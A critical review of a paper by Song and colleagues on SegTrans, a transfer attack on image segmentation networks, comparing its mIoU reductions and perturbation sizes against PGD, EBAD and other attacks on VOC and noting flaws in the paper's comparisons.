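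The table shows results for perturbations computed on an FCN with a ResNet-50 backbone and applied to DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101 on VOC, where the clean score was 75.62. Song and colleagues report image quality as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which converts to a typical change per pixel value:

root mean square change = 255 / 10^(PSNR/20)

| Attack at ε = 8 (*SegTrans*) | mIoU points removed | Typical change, in levels |
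|---|---|---|
| PGD | 37.93 | 3.3 |
| SegPGD | 41.34 | 3.3 |
| CosPGD | 39.15 | 3.3 |
| TranSegPGD | 39.20 | 3.3 |
| EBAD (several source networks) | 49.91 | 3.3 |
| MI-FGSM (accumulated gradients) | 51.10 | 6.2 |
| SegTrans | 62.60 | 7.5 |

The paper reports identical VOC results for dynamic scaling and another attack on this target. This is probably a copying error, so the table omits both results.

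SegTrans removes the most points here and beats EBAD, the strongest earlier method, by an average of 8.55 points over twelve tests. But it also uses nearly the whole budget, while PGD's typical change is less than half of it. The pseudocode updates the perturbation for every masked copy, so ten iterations may include fifty updates, which would move pixel values further. A fairer test would give PGD larger steps, or more of them, until its perturbations were as large as those of SegTrans.

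Perturbation size doesn't fully explain the differences between attacks, since EBAD does much better than PGD with equally small changes. Song and colleagues report that random noise lowered mIoU by only 2.53 points, but they don't state how strong the noise was.

The source network matters as much as the attack method. SegTrans lowered the same DeepLabV3+'s mIoU by 35.03 points when the source FCN had a MobileNet backbone and by 62.60 when it had ResNet-50. With ResNet-101, the same backbone design as the target's, the drop was 73.56 points, leaving an mIoU of about 2.

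Song and colleagues did not include ordinary FGSM in the comparison. Its typical change at this budget would be close to 8 levels, about the same as SegTrans's, so including it would have shown how much SegTrans gains from its repeated masked gradients.
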